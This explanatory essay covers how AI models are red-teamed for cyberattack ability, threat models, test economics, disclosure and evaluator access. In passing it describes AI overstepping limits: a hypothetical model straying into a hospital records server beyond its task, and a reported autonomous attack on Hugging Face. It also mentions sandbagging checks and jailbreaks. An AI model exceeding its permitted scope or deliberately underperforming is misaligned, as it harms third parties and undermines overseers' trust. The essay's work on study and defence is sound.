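# Testing AI models from an attacker's point of view: red-teaming for AI-assisted cyberattacks and its limits

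## What does it mean to test an AI model from an attacker's point of view?

Red-teaming is the practice of having a group play the adversary, with permission, to find out how a system would fare against a real one. Armies did it first, and computer security adopted it from them. Since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, AI developers, government institutes and hired specialists have increasingly red-teamed AI models. When the concern is hacking, they test what a model can do in a cyberattack, how much it helps a person attempting one, and whether the developer's safeguards (trained refusals, automatic filters, account monitoring, restricted access) prevent misuse. Most of the vocabulary and much of the method come from ordinary computer security, where both are easier to understand.

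### Red teams in computer security

Suppose a hospital has a website for booking appointments, a few hundred staff computers and a server that holds patient records. Its managers want to know whether an intruder could reach the records. They can buy several services that have similar names but reveal quite different things.

The cheapest test is a vulnerability scan, in which a program checks the hospital's machines and lists those with known weaknesses. The *Vulnerability Scanning* entry in the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary covers only this. The list might include an out-of-date component on the booking site, but nobody has yet tried to get in through it.

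In a penetration test, people try to break in. They work under agreed constraints, often with the same tools as real attackers, and according to NIST's *penetration testing* entry they mostly look for combinations of flaws that yield more access than any one flaw alone. For example, they may be able to reach the records only by combining the out-of-date component with a password that two departments share. The hospital gets a list of the routes they found, and its engineers close them.

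A red-team exercise starts with an attacker's goal, such as taking a hospital's records without getting caught. The team can call the help desk under a false name or walk through an unlocked door if that is easier than attacking the website. NIST's *red team* entry describes a group "authorized and organized to emulate a potential adversary's attack or exploitation capabilities", whose job also includes demonstrating what works for the defenders, known as the blue team. The exercise tests the defenders as much as the software, so a hospital whose software has very few flaws can still do badly if no one reads an alarm that goes off at three in the morning.

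Adversary emulation is even more specific because testers imitate a particular attacker. If a ransomware gang has been attacking hospitals, testers work through published reports of its methods, checking at each step whether a hospital would detect or stop the gang.

Specialists disagree about whether red teaming includes emulation, which means copying the methods of known attackers. *MITRE ATT&CK* (Strom, Applebaum and colleagues, 2018) excludes it, defining red teaming as work done with an adversarial mindset but without known intelligence about real attackers. The European Central Bank (2025), which supervises the euro area's largest banks, uses the term more widely and has them undergo "intelligence-led red-team tests" that copy the methods of real groups. The wider sense is more useful for AI. In that sense, a red team is any authorised group that plays the adversary, and emulation is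 red teaming that copies a specific, known adversary.

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the "red" in red-teaming to Kriegsspiel, a Prussian army tabletop war game of 1812 with blue pieces for Prussia and red ones for the enemy. During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, ran simulations in which red stood for the Soviet Union. Red-teaming of computer systems began in the 1960s, when machines began to serve many users at once and hold their data side by side in memory. *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust* (MacKenzie and Pottinger, 1997) describes how RAND staff tried to get around the controls of such systems for the US government. In 1972, an Air Force panel reported that "tiger teams", an early name for these groups, had succeeded every time they tried. The panel thought that patching one hole after another was probably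 futile and wanted security built into the design.

A 1997 exercise had a larger effect. *Eligible Receiver 97* (Martelle, 2018) reconstructs it from declassified documents. A red team from the National Security Agency played North Korean, Iranian and Cuban forces. Using off-the-shelf equipment and tools from the open internet, it penetrated Defense Department networks and seriously degraded military command systems. The team's chief targeting officer recalled that the defenders were on the run by the third day, and that the team had used only about 30% of what it could have. In December 1998 the department set up its first joint cyber command, a forerunner of today's US Cyber Command. The exercise also showed that the division of responsibilities among the defenders got in the way of a response, a problem that a scan for weak machines could not have found.

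### The attack chain and the ATT&CK catalogue

An attack chain is the sequence of stages in an intrusion, from first scouting to final harm. *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense* (Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin, 2020; originally 2011) presents a well-known version, developed at the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin, with seven stages. The intruder studies the target, prepares a weapon, delivers it, triggers it, establishes a lasting foothold and controls that foothold remotely. Only then can the intruder go after data or do damage. The triggering stage usually depends on an exploit, a working way to make use of a software flaw. If the people who could fix the flaw do not know about it, it is called a zero-day, and no patch for it exists.

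An attack is called a chain because an intruder has to get through every stage, so a defender who blocks any one of them stops that attempt. Hutchins and colleagues therefore thought the industry's fixation on zero-days was short-sighted. If someone enters the hospital through an unknown flaw in the booking site but then installs a remote-control program that the hospital's monitoring already recognises, the defenders can still stop the attack, provided they are watching the later stages and act in time. Hutchins and colleagues expected determined intruders to come back with something changed. An AI model that is superb at finding flaws may be poor at everything that follows, so a test of one stage measures only its ability at that stage.

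ATT&CK, the catalogue that Strom and colleagues describe, divides attacks into much smaller parts. MITRE, a non-profit organisation that does research for the US government, built it for exercises on part of its own network, where one team imitated known attackers and another tried to detect them. Its "tactics" are the attacker's short-term goals and its "techniques" are the means. For example, stealing account names and passwords is a tactic, and the catalogue lists the ways attackers have done it as techniques. The first public version, in 2015, had 96 techniques under 9 tactics. The October 2026 version has 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques for ordinary organisational networks alone, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026).

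Red teams use the catalogue to plan exercises, and blue teams use it to look for gaps. It also gives people who study AI-enabled attacks a common vocabulary. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) uses it to classify real cases from a year of investigations at the AI company Anthropic. Strom and colleagues warn against treating it as a checklist, partly because many entries describe things that honest administrators do every day. It is also limited for AI testing because MITRE compiles it from what attackers have been seen to do. MITRE's October release added AI-enabled techniques and an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government systems, but a new technique devised by a model would have no entry until somebody had observed it.

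### What changes when the subject is an AI model

An AI model can be the target of an attack. For example, somebody might trick a hospital's appointment chatbot into giving away patient details, and a lot of AI red-teaming looks for weaknesses of that kind. In tests for AI-assisted cyberattacks, the model is more often the attacker's tool, or the attacker itself, and somebody else's network is at risk. These tests may measure three different properties of the model.

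One part of the testing measures the model's ability to attack. Testers do this with the safeguards off, because they could otherwise mistake a refusal for inability. They may give the model capture-the-flag tasks, which are self-contained hacking puzzles solved by finding a hidden piece of data, or put it on a cyber range, a simulated computer network for practising or testing attacks. The model usually works as an agent, meaning that the software around it lets it repeatedly run commands, read the results and choose its next step without a person approving each move. Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*, contrast this with older automated tools, which apply pre-programmed rules to known flaws. An agent can adapt to an unfamiliar system.

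In an autonomous attack, an agent is given only a goal and carries out the steps itself. Another form of ability is uplift, which is how much better a person does at a task with AI than without it. A model can have one without the other. One that fails halfway through an autonomous attack may still help a beginner a great deal, and one that can run a routine attack unattended may be no help to an expert.

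A test of safeguards has a different adversary, a user with bad intentions. A tester plays this user and tries to get help that the public version of the model is supposed to withhold. This measures how well the safeguards work, regardless of how skilled the model is.

In the remaining kind of test, nobody has bad intentions. The testers give the model a legitimate job with limits and watch whether it keeps to them. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) separates this worry, misalignment, from misuse. It notes that concern about misalignment treats the software itself as the adversary, and that the closest parallel in ordinary security is the insider threat, an employee who abuses legitimate access. The paper judged that misaligned systems posed very little risk in 2025 and had mostly misbehaved in artificial scenarios. That judgement concerned much weaker models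 than those of late 2026, and the paper said the problem might grow as agents became more capable.

Suppose testers build a replica of the hospital's network and put two models through all three tests. The figures are invented.

| Test | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards off, told to reach the records: runs in which it succeeds | 9 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Public version, asked by a supposed criminal for help with the same attack: requests it goes along with | 0 of 50 | 40 of 50 |
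| Employed to check the booking site and nothing else: runs in which it strays into the records server | 3 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

Model A is the more dangerous of the two, although the middle row alone would suggest Model B. Model B readily helps criminals, but on this evidence its help is not very useful. Model A's clean record in the middle row protects the hospital only while attackers have to use the developer's service. If the developer publishes the model for anyone to download and run, or if somebody steals it, an attacker can remove the safeguards, and then the top row is the one that matters. Zhuo and colleagues make this objection to relying on safeguards at all.

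Model A's consistent refusal to help criminals also doesn't predict how it will behave when doing legitimate work. In the bottom row, nobody asked it for anything improper, but it found a way into the records server while doing its task and used it. Model B's perfect score in that row isn't very reassuring either, because a model that sticks to its assigned task will also do so when a criminal assigns the task.

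The one real connection between the rows is that a low score in the top row limits how much the other two matter, because a model that cannot attack at all can do little harm by complying or by straying. That is a good reason to measure ability first. But this reasoning depends heavily on the score being accurate, and a zero may mean only that the testers gave the model poor tools or too little time.

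### The case for borrowing from computer security

AI red-teaming developed quickly and largely apart from the older practice. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) found that it was central to policy debates and company announcements, while significant questions remained about what the term meant. Official wording has not clarified the term much. *AI Red Teaming*, from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, defines it as third-party evaluation of the safety and security of AI systems, which leaves out a developer's own red team and does not mention an adversary. But the document advises AI evaluators to build on four decades of software testing rather than start from scratch.

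Sinha and colleagues develop that advice into a full argument. They hold that AI red-teaming is a branch of cyber red-teaming, which has already adapted to the internet, cloud services and connected devices. Their main reason is that attackers target the weakest part of a system, and a chatbot or an agent consists of one or more models inside many layers of ordinary software. An attacker who can log in to the administration page of the hospital's chatbot with the factory password won't spend a month coaxing secrets out of the chatbot. Sinha and colleagues define red-teaming as imitating attackers, which a team doesn't do if it tests only the model or only the software around it.

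A review of 99 papers on AI red teams and 69 on cyber red teams shows how far apart the two communities are. Every AI paper involved an attack on an AI component, and none of the cyber papers did. No AI paper reported the groundwork of a security engagement, such as agreeing terms with the system's owner beforehand, scanning, or analysing vulnerabilities. The review covers only published work, though, and company red teams do not write up everything they do.

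According to Sinha and colleagues, AI red-teaming most lacks threat models, which describe who might attack, with what skill, resources and aims, and by what route. It also lacks settled rules of engagement, which fix the scope of a test in advance and protect testers who act in good faith, and reliable channels for disclosing what they find. For example, researchers who discovered a method of extracting training data from models told OpenAI, which fixed the problem, but Google later released models with the same weakness. A smaller complaint is that most tools for AI red-teaming are research code that nobody maintains.

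Cyber red teams also have gaps in their expertise. They are used to software whose source code people can read and whose faults tend to be isolated mistakes with small fixes. An AI model's failures are hard to predict and hard to explain afterwards, and its behaviour can vary from run to run, so a single attempt is weak evidence of how it will behave. Many weaknesses have no known fix. Researchers have studied adversarial examples, inputs altered so that an image classifier misreads them, for over a decade with little progress towards one. Security specialists have met unfixable flaws before, in processor designs and in the protocol that routes internet traffic. They responded by surrounding the weak part with other defences and making attacks harder to carry out, and the paper recommends the same for AI.

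Some researchers think AI and software are fundamentally different and want separate disclosure centres and reward schemes for people who report AI flaws. They fear that software security practices would impose the wrong structure on a fast-changing field. Sinha and colleagues reply that attackers ignore the distinction, and that safe components can combine into an unsafe system. Their argument is persuasive when the AI system is the target, but it needs some adjusting when the model is the attacker's tool, because the "system" then includes everything else the attacker could use, including other companies' models.

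Majumdar and colleagues agree that testers look too narrowly at the model, and they too want AI red teams to draw on security's experience. But they go further, arguing that the security field has itself reduced red-teaming to a contest in breaking things, and that a proper red team would start before the system is built by asking whether it should exist in that form. Few tests of hacking ability are this broad, and they could hardly be once the model is finished.

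The missing threat models harm tests of AI-assisted hacking the most. Jailbreaks are tricks that get a model to produce what its developer has forbidden. Sinha and colleagues cite the criticism that jailbreak researchers may count each success without checking whether a web search would have turned up the same material. If it would have, the jailbreak has given an expert nothing, though it may still have saved a beginner a week. Which of these matters depends on which attacker the test is supposed to represent.

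## Which attackers are the tests meant to represent?

Anyone who tests a model's hacking ability makes assumptions about the attacker, whether or not they describe one. If they stop the model after 30 commands, they assume an attacker who gives up after 30 commands. If they give it the address of a vulnerable machine, they assume that somebody has already picked the victim and found the weak spot. A threat model is a written account of these assumptions, which lets other people judge whether a score is relevant to the attacker they are worried about.

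### What a threat model has to fix

When AI developers describe an attacker, they mostly describe the attacker's skill, often vaguely. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) compares the safety policies of twelve AI developers as of April 2026. Five did not describe a cyberattacker at all. Others wrote of "low-skilled" or "well-resourced" actors without defining either term. The start-up Magic gave an unusually concrete description of a talented computer science undergraduate who, with three months and $1 million of computing, has a substantial chance of breaking critical infrastructure.

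Zhang grades skill with AI separately from knowledge of hacking. An experienced hacker may be bad at using a chatbot, and an engineer who can retrain a model may never have broken into a system. These two attackers need different kinds of help, so a test that suits one can be wrong for the other.

Money and time determine how many attempts an attacker gets. If a model completes an intrusion in one run out of twenty, an attacker who can make five independent runs has about a 23% chance of at least one success, and one who can make a hundred has a better than 99% chance, provided that the failures don't alert anybody. Zhang also cites work by the UK AI Security Institute in which models succeeded more often at hacking tasks when they had a larger computing budget, so a test with a small budget can underestimate a well-funded attacker. Real intruders can also take their time. According to Mandiant,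 a security company whose figures Zhang uses to calibrate a time scale, the median intruder in 2025 had been inside a network for 14 days before anyone noticed, and about 12% had been there for more than six months.

Which test result matters depends on the attacker's aim. A thief who fails at one company can try the next, and so cares about a model's average success over many victims. A spy ordered to get into a particular ministry cares only about success there. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, therefore define each of their nine scenarios by the attacker, the target and the type of attack, and infer the aim from these.

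Testers also have to decide what access the attacker has to the model. Murray and colleagues assume the attacker can use all of the model's dangerous abilities, either because the attacker has bypassed the safeguards or because anyone can download and modify the model. That is a reasonable worst case for a closed model and close to the normal case for a downloadable one. Zhang found that major developers of downloadable models, such as DeepSeek and MiniMax, have largely not published descriptions of the attackers they have in mind, although they cannot withdraw a model after releasing it.

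Finally, a test in which the model operates alone represents an attacker who gives it a goal and does nothing more. Many real attackers would keep working with the model, correcting its mistakes and taking over when it got stuck.

Murray and colleagues grade attackers on a scale from the RAND Corporation, which runs from amateur attempts at level 1 to the top-priority operations of the most capable states at level 5. Level 2 is one competent person with a few weeks, personal equipment and up to $10,000, and criminal syndicates are at level 3. Zhang thinks that a single grade leaves out too much and prefers six separate grades, for skill with AI, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. One of Zhang's examples is a gang of five that has money and is good with AI, but knows little about its targets and wants to be paid within a week. To represent this gang, Zhang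 suggests testing whether a model speeds up research on a victim over several working sessions. The grading still takes judgement, since Zhang gives the gang the grade for infrastructure that an attacker owns and controls, even though the gang rents its infrastructure.

### Google DeepMind's bottleneck analysis

Google DeepMind started from the attack instead of the attacker. *Evaluating potential cybersecurity threats of advanced AI* (Flynn, Rodriguez and Popa, 2025) presented a framework based on Google's Threat Intelligence Group's records of more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks in 20 countries. The records show where attackers thought of using AI, which is not necessarily where it would help them most, and they omit anyone Google didn't notice.

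The researchers chose seven typical attack chains using these records, public incident reports and specialists' advice. They looked for attacks that are common, do serious damage and seem likely to benefit from AI. The seven are phishing (deceptive messages), malicious software, denial of service (overloading a system until it stops working), interception of traffic between two parties, zero-day attacks, and two ways of abusing flawed websites.

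They then searched each chain for bottlenecks, the stages that have traditionally required the most skilled labour, time or money from attackers. In phishing, one bottleneck is learning enough about the victim to write a convincing message. In a zero-day attack, the attacker has to find an unknown flaw, build a reliable exploit and use it before anyone issues a patch.

The last step was to aim tests at the bottlenecks. Ideally, these tests would measure how much time the model saves, how reliably it succeeds, how much expertise its user still needs and how easily it can repeat the work on other targets. The researchers proposed combining these savings into one score, possibly giving more weight to common or critical attacks. In their own trial, however, they mainly counted how often the model succeeded, which is only indirect evidence of a saving.

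That trial used 50 capture-the-flag challenges. Some involved a single software flaw, some required the model to avoid detection, and some took place on small simulated networks. An experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash, limited to 30 commands per attempt, solved 12 of the 50. It solved 40% of the challenges that involved staying hidden and similar skills, but only about 6% of those that involved exploiting flaws. The researchers concluded that it could neither carry out a complete attack nor help much with a serious one. Models of late 2026 are far stronger, so that conclusion is out of date. Flynn and colleagues also found that existing tests often overlooked how an intruder hides (evasion) and keeps long-term access (persistence), and this finding is less dated.

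Flynn and colleagues introduced the 50 challenges as a benchmark that DeepMind had created, though outside organisations had helped to develop them. In a later version of the accompanying paper, the abstract omits the number and refers to "externally developed" evaluations, which makes it clearer that people outside DeepMind had a large part in deciding what the model would face.

DeepMind's choice of attack chains has also drawn criticism. Murray and colleagues object that its seven categories do not describe whole attacks, since phishing, for example, is usually one step in a larger attack. Their own scenarios include ransomware, data theft with extortion, and sabotage of industrial equipment. The choice matters for release decisions because, as their companion paper *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) explains, scenarios can support such a decision only if they represent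 a sufficiently large part of the risk.

### Why cost matters more than novelty

A model can make attacks more common without inventing anything, by reducing the effort or money needed at a stage that was holding attackers back. Even a brilliant new technique makes little difference if it only helps with a stage that was already easy.

Suppose an extortion gang is considering small companies as targets and expects to collect an average of $6,000 per company, counting failed attempts. The figures in this example are invented.

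| Stage | Without AI | AI writes the emails | AI does most of the expert's work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a victim and writing a deceptive email | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| Getting from the first account to the valuable data | $8,000 | $8,000 | $2,000 |
| Collecting the ransom and laundering it | $1,900 | $1,900 | $1,900 |
| Total cost | $10,000 | $9,900 | $4,000 |
| Expected result | $4,000 loss | $3,900 loss | $2,000 profit |

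A model that wrote perfect emails for free would make a good demonstration, but it would save the gang 1%, and small companies would still be a bad investment. Cutting the expert's work by three quarters would make small companies worth attacking, even if the model did nothing at that stage that a competent intruder couldn't do. Further progress at that stage would be worth less, because even if the model did all of the expert's work for free, each attack would still cost $2,000, nearly all of it for collecting and laundering the money.

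Some limits don't appear in a table of costs. If a gang's expert can manage 20 intrusions a year and its money launderer can handle 30 payments, a model that allows 200 intrusions brings in at most 10 more payments. Golden Gate Institute's *Attack Chain Analyses* argues more generally that an advance in AI significantly increases the number of attacks if it helps with every step that limits their rate, if the increase does not provoke a strong reaction such as retaliation, and if defenders do not gain as much from the same advance. Golden Gate Institute criticises DeepMind's analysis for leaving out "softer" work such as money laundering, as well as the balance between attack and defence.

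### Does a shortage of experts protect ordinary organisations?

Before AI, the small companies in the example were safe because they weren't worth an expert's time. In *Offense at Scale*, Irregular, a company that tests the hacking abilities of AI models, extends this reasoning to organisations in general and calls the effect "attacker scarcity". It argues that a software company with 50 employees has little to fear from expert intruders, however weak its defences, because the few people with the necessary skill have more valuable targets. If models take over the slow, specialised parts of the work, the same experts can attack many more organisations and less skilled people can join in.

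Irregular also accuses early testers of an "autonomy-first bias", meaning that they concentrated on whether a model could complete an intrusion alone. A model that got through the hardest stage and then failed at an easy one would score zero, even though a person could have finished the job.

Irregular has a commercial interest in this argument because it sells testing and builds defences. In *Introducing Frontier AI Security*, it announced $80 million in funding and millions of dollars in annual revenue, and described the UK government as a partner. It also said that Google DeepMind researchers had used its platform for their paper, and that it had written a study with RAND on the theft of AI models. The five-level scale of attackers comes from that study. Older documents may call the company Pattern Labs, its previous name according to SecurityWeek's *Irregular Raises $80 Million for AI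 Security Testing Lab*. Irregular's commercial interest and connections don't make the argument wrong, but a good deal of the evidence about AI and attackers comes from a small circle of organisations.

The evidence in *Offense at Scale* is mostly about models' abilities. Its main example is a task from Irregular's own collection that requires a model to find and exploit a flaw in a service that checks digital signatures. Success on this task is a good reason to think that models can do some expert work, but it isn't evidence that intruders have begun to target companies with 50 employees.

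Irregular says little about what else limits attackers. Golden Gate Institute expects only slight growth in the simplest attacks that flood a victim with traffic, because AI does little to increase the number of easily hijacked machines or profitable, unprotected victims. Some targeted scams may also run out of suitable victims, and people who have heard about AI-written messages may become harder to fool. Law enforcement seems likely to limit attackers less, since Golden Gate Institute expects it to have much effect only if things get much worse. AI could also loosen some of these limits by automating money transfers and, eventually, negotiations over stolen data.

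To estimate the combined effect, Murray and colleagues modelled how AI changes the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes, the chance of success and the damage in each of nine scenarios. The results for ransomware fit Irregular's argument fairly well, because more attackers go after small companies while the number targeting large ones hardly rises. But the number of attempts per attacker was not the main source of change in any scenario. The reasons included a greater risk of detection by the police and a lack of infrastructure, neither of which Irregular discusses.

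These estimates are weak evidence for either side. Nine human specialists estimated AI's effect in one scenario, ransomware against small companies. For the other scenarios, the estimates came from an AI model playing several specialists. Where both made estimates, the humans' figures for the increase in harm were much larger than the model's, in some cases more than ten times as large. Murray and colleagues call their results illustrative and advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. One co-author is a founder of Irregular, so the partial agreement with Irregular is not fully independent.

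Defenders can use AI too, but Irregular argues that attackers gain more from it because they can pick the weakest point while defenders must protect everything. This is true of breaking in. Once an intruder is inside, the attack chain can favour the defender, but only if somebody is watching the network. Many small organisations have nobody to do that, so Irregular's argument is strongest for the organisations that relied most on being overlooked. How quickly they lose that protection depends largely on the routine parts of crime, such as getting paid.

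### Novices, criminals and states

A novice mainly lacks knowledge, so the most direct test is an uplift trial, which compares beginners who have a model with beginners who don't on the same tasks. Zhang warns that the results depend heavily on who takes part, how long they have and which tasks they get. A test of autonomous attacks is also informative, because a user's lack of skill matters much less if a model can do everything from a one-line instruction. However, the test should use tools that a novice could set up, because a high score that depends on months of work by professional engineers is better evidence of what an attacker who can hire such engineers could do.

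Skilled criminals already know how to break in, so they care more about how many victims they can get through in a week. Testers can learn most about them by timing the stages of an attack that take the most resources, with a person in charge, across many different targets. A single capture-the-flag score doesn't measure how long those stages take. Deceiving an employee is one of the most common ways into a company, but Murray and colleagues had no suitable benchmark for social engineering, the manipulation of people, and had to rely on two collections of technical tasks instead.

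A state agency may have experts, money, specialised tools and years to work. AI might help such an attacker find zero-days faster, run more operations at once or stay hidden for longer. A realistic test would give experts a model and a large budget, and have them work for weeks or months against a well-secured network with active defenders. This would be expensive, and testers would have to guess at much of what they were imitating. Murray and colleagues kept their state scenarios general because states' methods are often unknown or highly varied.

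Testers therefore know least about the state attacker, even though tests of particular skills, such as finding zero-days, cover part of what a state would want. The espionage scenario shows how little evidence they have. Murray and colleagues' model indicated that the AI of late 2025 would reduce the harm from state espionage. The simulated specialists reasoned that AI tools would get in the way of such capable intruders, so they lowered several factors slightly. Together these small cuts greatly reduced the total, and the specialists' unusually narrow ranges of estimates pulled the average down further. Testers can't infer how much AI would help a state from results for weaker attackers, because Murray and colleagues found no consistent relationship across the nine scenarios between an attacker's skill and the benefit from AI.

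## Who runs the tests, and under what rules?

Most experts on state hackers work for governments, while the people who know an AI model best work for the company that built it. Neither group is necessarily good at designing hacking tests, so developers also bring in specialists, and several organisations may test the same model. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, OpenAI named the US and British government institutes, the evaluation groups METR and Apollo Research, and Irregular among its outside testers. OpenAI had given outside testers early versions of its o3 model as well as the candidates for release.

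### What each party can see

A developer's own team has the most access to a model. It can test the model throughout training, change it, read the records of its use and inspect the safeguards from the inside. It can also run some experiments that are hardly possible elsewhere. Before releasing gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download, OpenAI wanted to know whether a malicious user could retrain it into a dangerous hacking assistant. Few outsiders have the equipment for retraining on that scale. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the company therefore ran the experiment itself and asked outsiders to review its methods and results over several weeks. OpenAI changed the final procedure in response to their comments and published its reasons for rejecting other suggestions. Such a review can catch a badly designed experiment, but the reviewers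 have to rely on the developer's records.

Hired specialists such as Irregular know more about attacking and less about the model. They normally use it through an interface, as a customer would, though sometimes with the safeguards off.

Government testers can draw on secret intelligence about real attackers. The UK AI Security Institute works with the National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of NIST. Their access to unreleased models has depended largely on voluntary agreements, such as those CAISI's predecessor signed with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. The two institutes also work together, and in July 2026 they published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. One test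 in the assessment gave models a known flaw and measured how often they could turn it into a complete exploit.

Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* reported in the summer of 2026 that US federal agencies had until 1 August to set up a classified process for benchmarking the most advanced models. In classified tests, testers can use what intelligence agencies know about attackers, and developers can't train a model on tasks they have never seen. But secrecy would also prevent outside researchers from checking whether the tests were any good.

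Independent evaluators, most of them non-profits, have tended to focus on whether models misbehave rather than on how well they hack. Their access varies by project. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR use their most capable internal models and read the models' raw chains of thought, the notes a model writes before it answers.

### One test from contract to report

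Suppose OpenAI hires Irregular to test how well an unreleased model can carry out cyberattacks. We can work out most of what would happen, because OpenAI has published excerpts from its contracts with outside testers and Irregular's *FrontierCyber* describes a set of hacking challenges that the company runs.

OpenAI and the outside testing company first sign a non-disclosure agreement and settle the scope. OpenAI says it leaves the methods to the outside team, which has to report a claim about a particular ability. It offers to pay all its testers, in money or in free use of its models, though some decline the money. Payment never depends on the result.

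Next, OpenAI supplies the model. By default testers get a version intended for the public, but for hacking tests OpenAI has supplied versions both with and without safeguards. It has also let some testers read the model's chain of thought, partly to check whether the model is deliberately doing badly. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks in June 2026, OpenAI gave it the final version, a "railfree" version (apparently without the usual safeguards) and a guide to setting up OpenAI's coding tool for the test. A tester in this position has to trust that the version the developer supplies is as capable as the one people will use.

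Irregular supplies the systems that the model attacks. It keeps racks of phones and routers, hosts ordinary databases and web services, controls what the model can reach on the network, and resets everything so that each run begins from the same position. Developers have become stricter about such arrangements. Captain Compliance's *Anthropic Resumes External AI Cybersecurity Testing After Claude Incidents* reports that Anthropic now imposes security requirements on outside evaluators. Developers have good reason to worry about who else might get hold of a model with its safeguards off, because attackers target evaluators too. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers stole a key to its account for public models and ran up a large bill, and that in May others probed its systems and tried to reach internal data. METR believes that the attackers got nothing sensitive, but it called both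 incidents near-misses.

During the run, Irregular records what the model does and looks for markers it has planted in the target. For example, it may install an app with an unusual name on a phone. If that name turns up in the reasoning of a model that should only have access to the browser, the model has probably got past a barrier, even if it never reaches its goal. A program checks for outright success, and experts read the records of runs that need interpretation. An AI model can help with the reading, but Irregular calibrates it against the experts' grades.

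Finally, Irregular writes its report. OpenAI often puts a summary in the system card, the document it publishes with a new model. Irregular needs OpenAI's written approval to publish its own account, and OpenAI says it uses this step to check confidentiality and factual accuracy. The excerpts set no deadline for OpenAI's answer. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI's newer principles for assessors also include time to fix problems before publication. A delay makes sense if the report describes a weakness in the safeguards that criminals could exploit as soon as they read about it.

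The contracts also treat everything a tester produces with an unreleased model as confidential. If Irregular found a model too dangerous to release, and OpenAI then shelved it, Irregular would still need permission to tell anyone. The most alarming results, which governments and other developers would most want to know about, could therefore be the hardest to publish. One contract excerpt ends confidentiality after two years, except for trade secrets.

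### What happens to the flaws that a test uncovers

Older hacking tests mostly used flaws that testers had planted or that were already public, so a model that succeeded did not put anyone new at risk. Irregular's challenges use current software and devices with no planted flaws. In the first runs, models found previously unknown flaws in several products, and Irregular began reporting them to the affected companies.

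Security researchers who find a flaw usually tell the vendor privately and withhold the details until there is a patch. OpenAI does the same with flaws it finds in other people's software, and normally publishes them only if the vendor or maintainer agrees, but it reserves the right to disclose a flaw when it thinks the public interest requires it. OpenAI expects its models to find more flaws, and more complicated ones, which may take longer to fix. That could leave small volunteer teams with more reports than they can handle.

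Disclosing a flaw also makes it less useful as a test, because a model may then succeed by remembering it or a patch may remove it. Irregular therefore compares models only on the same version of its challenges and at the same time. A tester who kept a flaw secret could keep using it to compare models, but everyone who relied on the software would remain exposed.

Private disclosure works best when one vendor can fix the problem, but no single vendor can fix a weakness in widely used cryptography. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government first. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods, but said that the weaknesses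 posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer US standards designed to resist quantum computers. Both companies moved up their own switch to those standards to the first half of 2027.

Outsiders can't check a claim like this without the details that would help an attacker. They do have some independent confirmation in this case: The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reported that Britain's cybersecurity agency had judged the discovery new and valid. The agency got its information from the US government. Organisations that use the affected algorithms know they should hurry, but they don't know which of their systems are most at risk.

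### How banks arrange their tests

Banks have paid people to attack them under official schemes since 2014, when the Bank of England launched CBEST. The European Central Bank and the EU's national central banks followed with TIBER-EU in 2018. In both schemes, a specialist intelligence company first studies who would want to attack the bank and how those groups operate, then turns its findings into scenarios. A red team carries out these scenarios against the bank's live systems. Only a few people at the bank know about the exercise, so its defenders react as they would to a real intruder. Afterwards the bank must plan how to fix what the red team found, and its supervisor follows the work. Since January 2025, EU law has required selected financial firms to undergo such tests, generally at least once every three years.

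AI testing already has some of these features, including permission, an agreed scope and outside specialists, but it makes less use of threat intelligence. Google DeepMind came closest to CBEST in this respect when it chose its attack chains partly from Google's records of attempts to misuse AI. Those records describe attackers in general, whereas a CBEST test begins with the likely enemies of one bank. An AI developer can't copy that exactly because it doesn't know whom its model might be used against. It could still ask intelligence specialists to describe several real groups and then test how much the model would help each of them.

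The larger difference is that an authority that can put pressure on the bank oversees the exercise and learns what it found. The testers also have to meet the scheme's standards, although, like an AI developer, the bank chooses and pays them, and the public rarely sees the results. The bank has its own strong reason to want the truth, since an intruder would be stealing from it and its customers. But if a criminal uses an AI model to rob a hospital, most of the loss falls on people who have no connection with the developer.

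### The embedded assessors of late 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every leading AI company give outside evaluators continuing, "employee-like" access, similar to that of bank supervisors who work alongside a bank's staff. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised employee-like access too. The proposal addressed a common complaint that outside evaluators often saw only the finished model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because a model can do harm inside the company long before release and much of the risk depends on the company's monitoring and procedures. It gives the example of OpenAI's autonomous systems attacking the AI company Hugging Face, an incident that arose much earlier in development.

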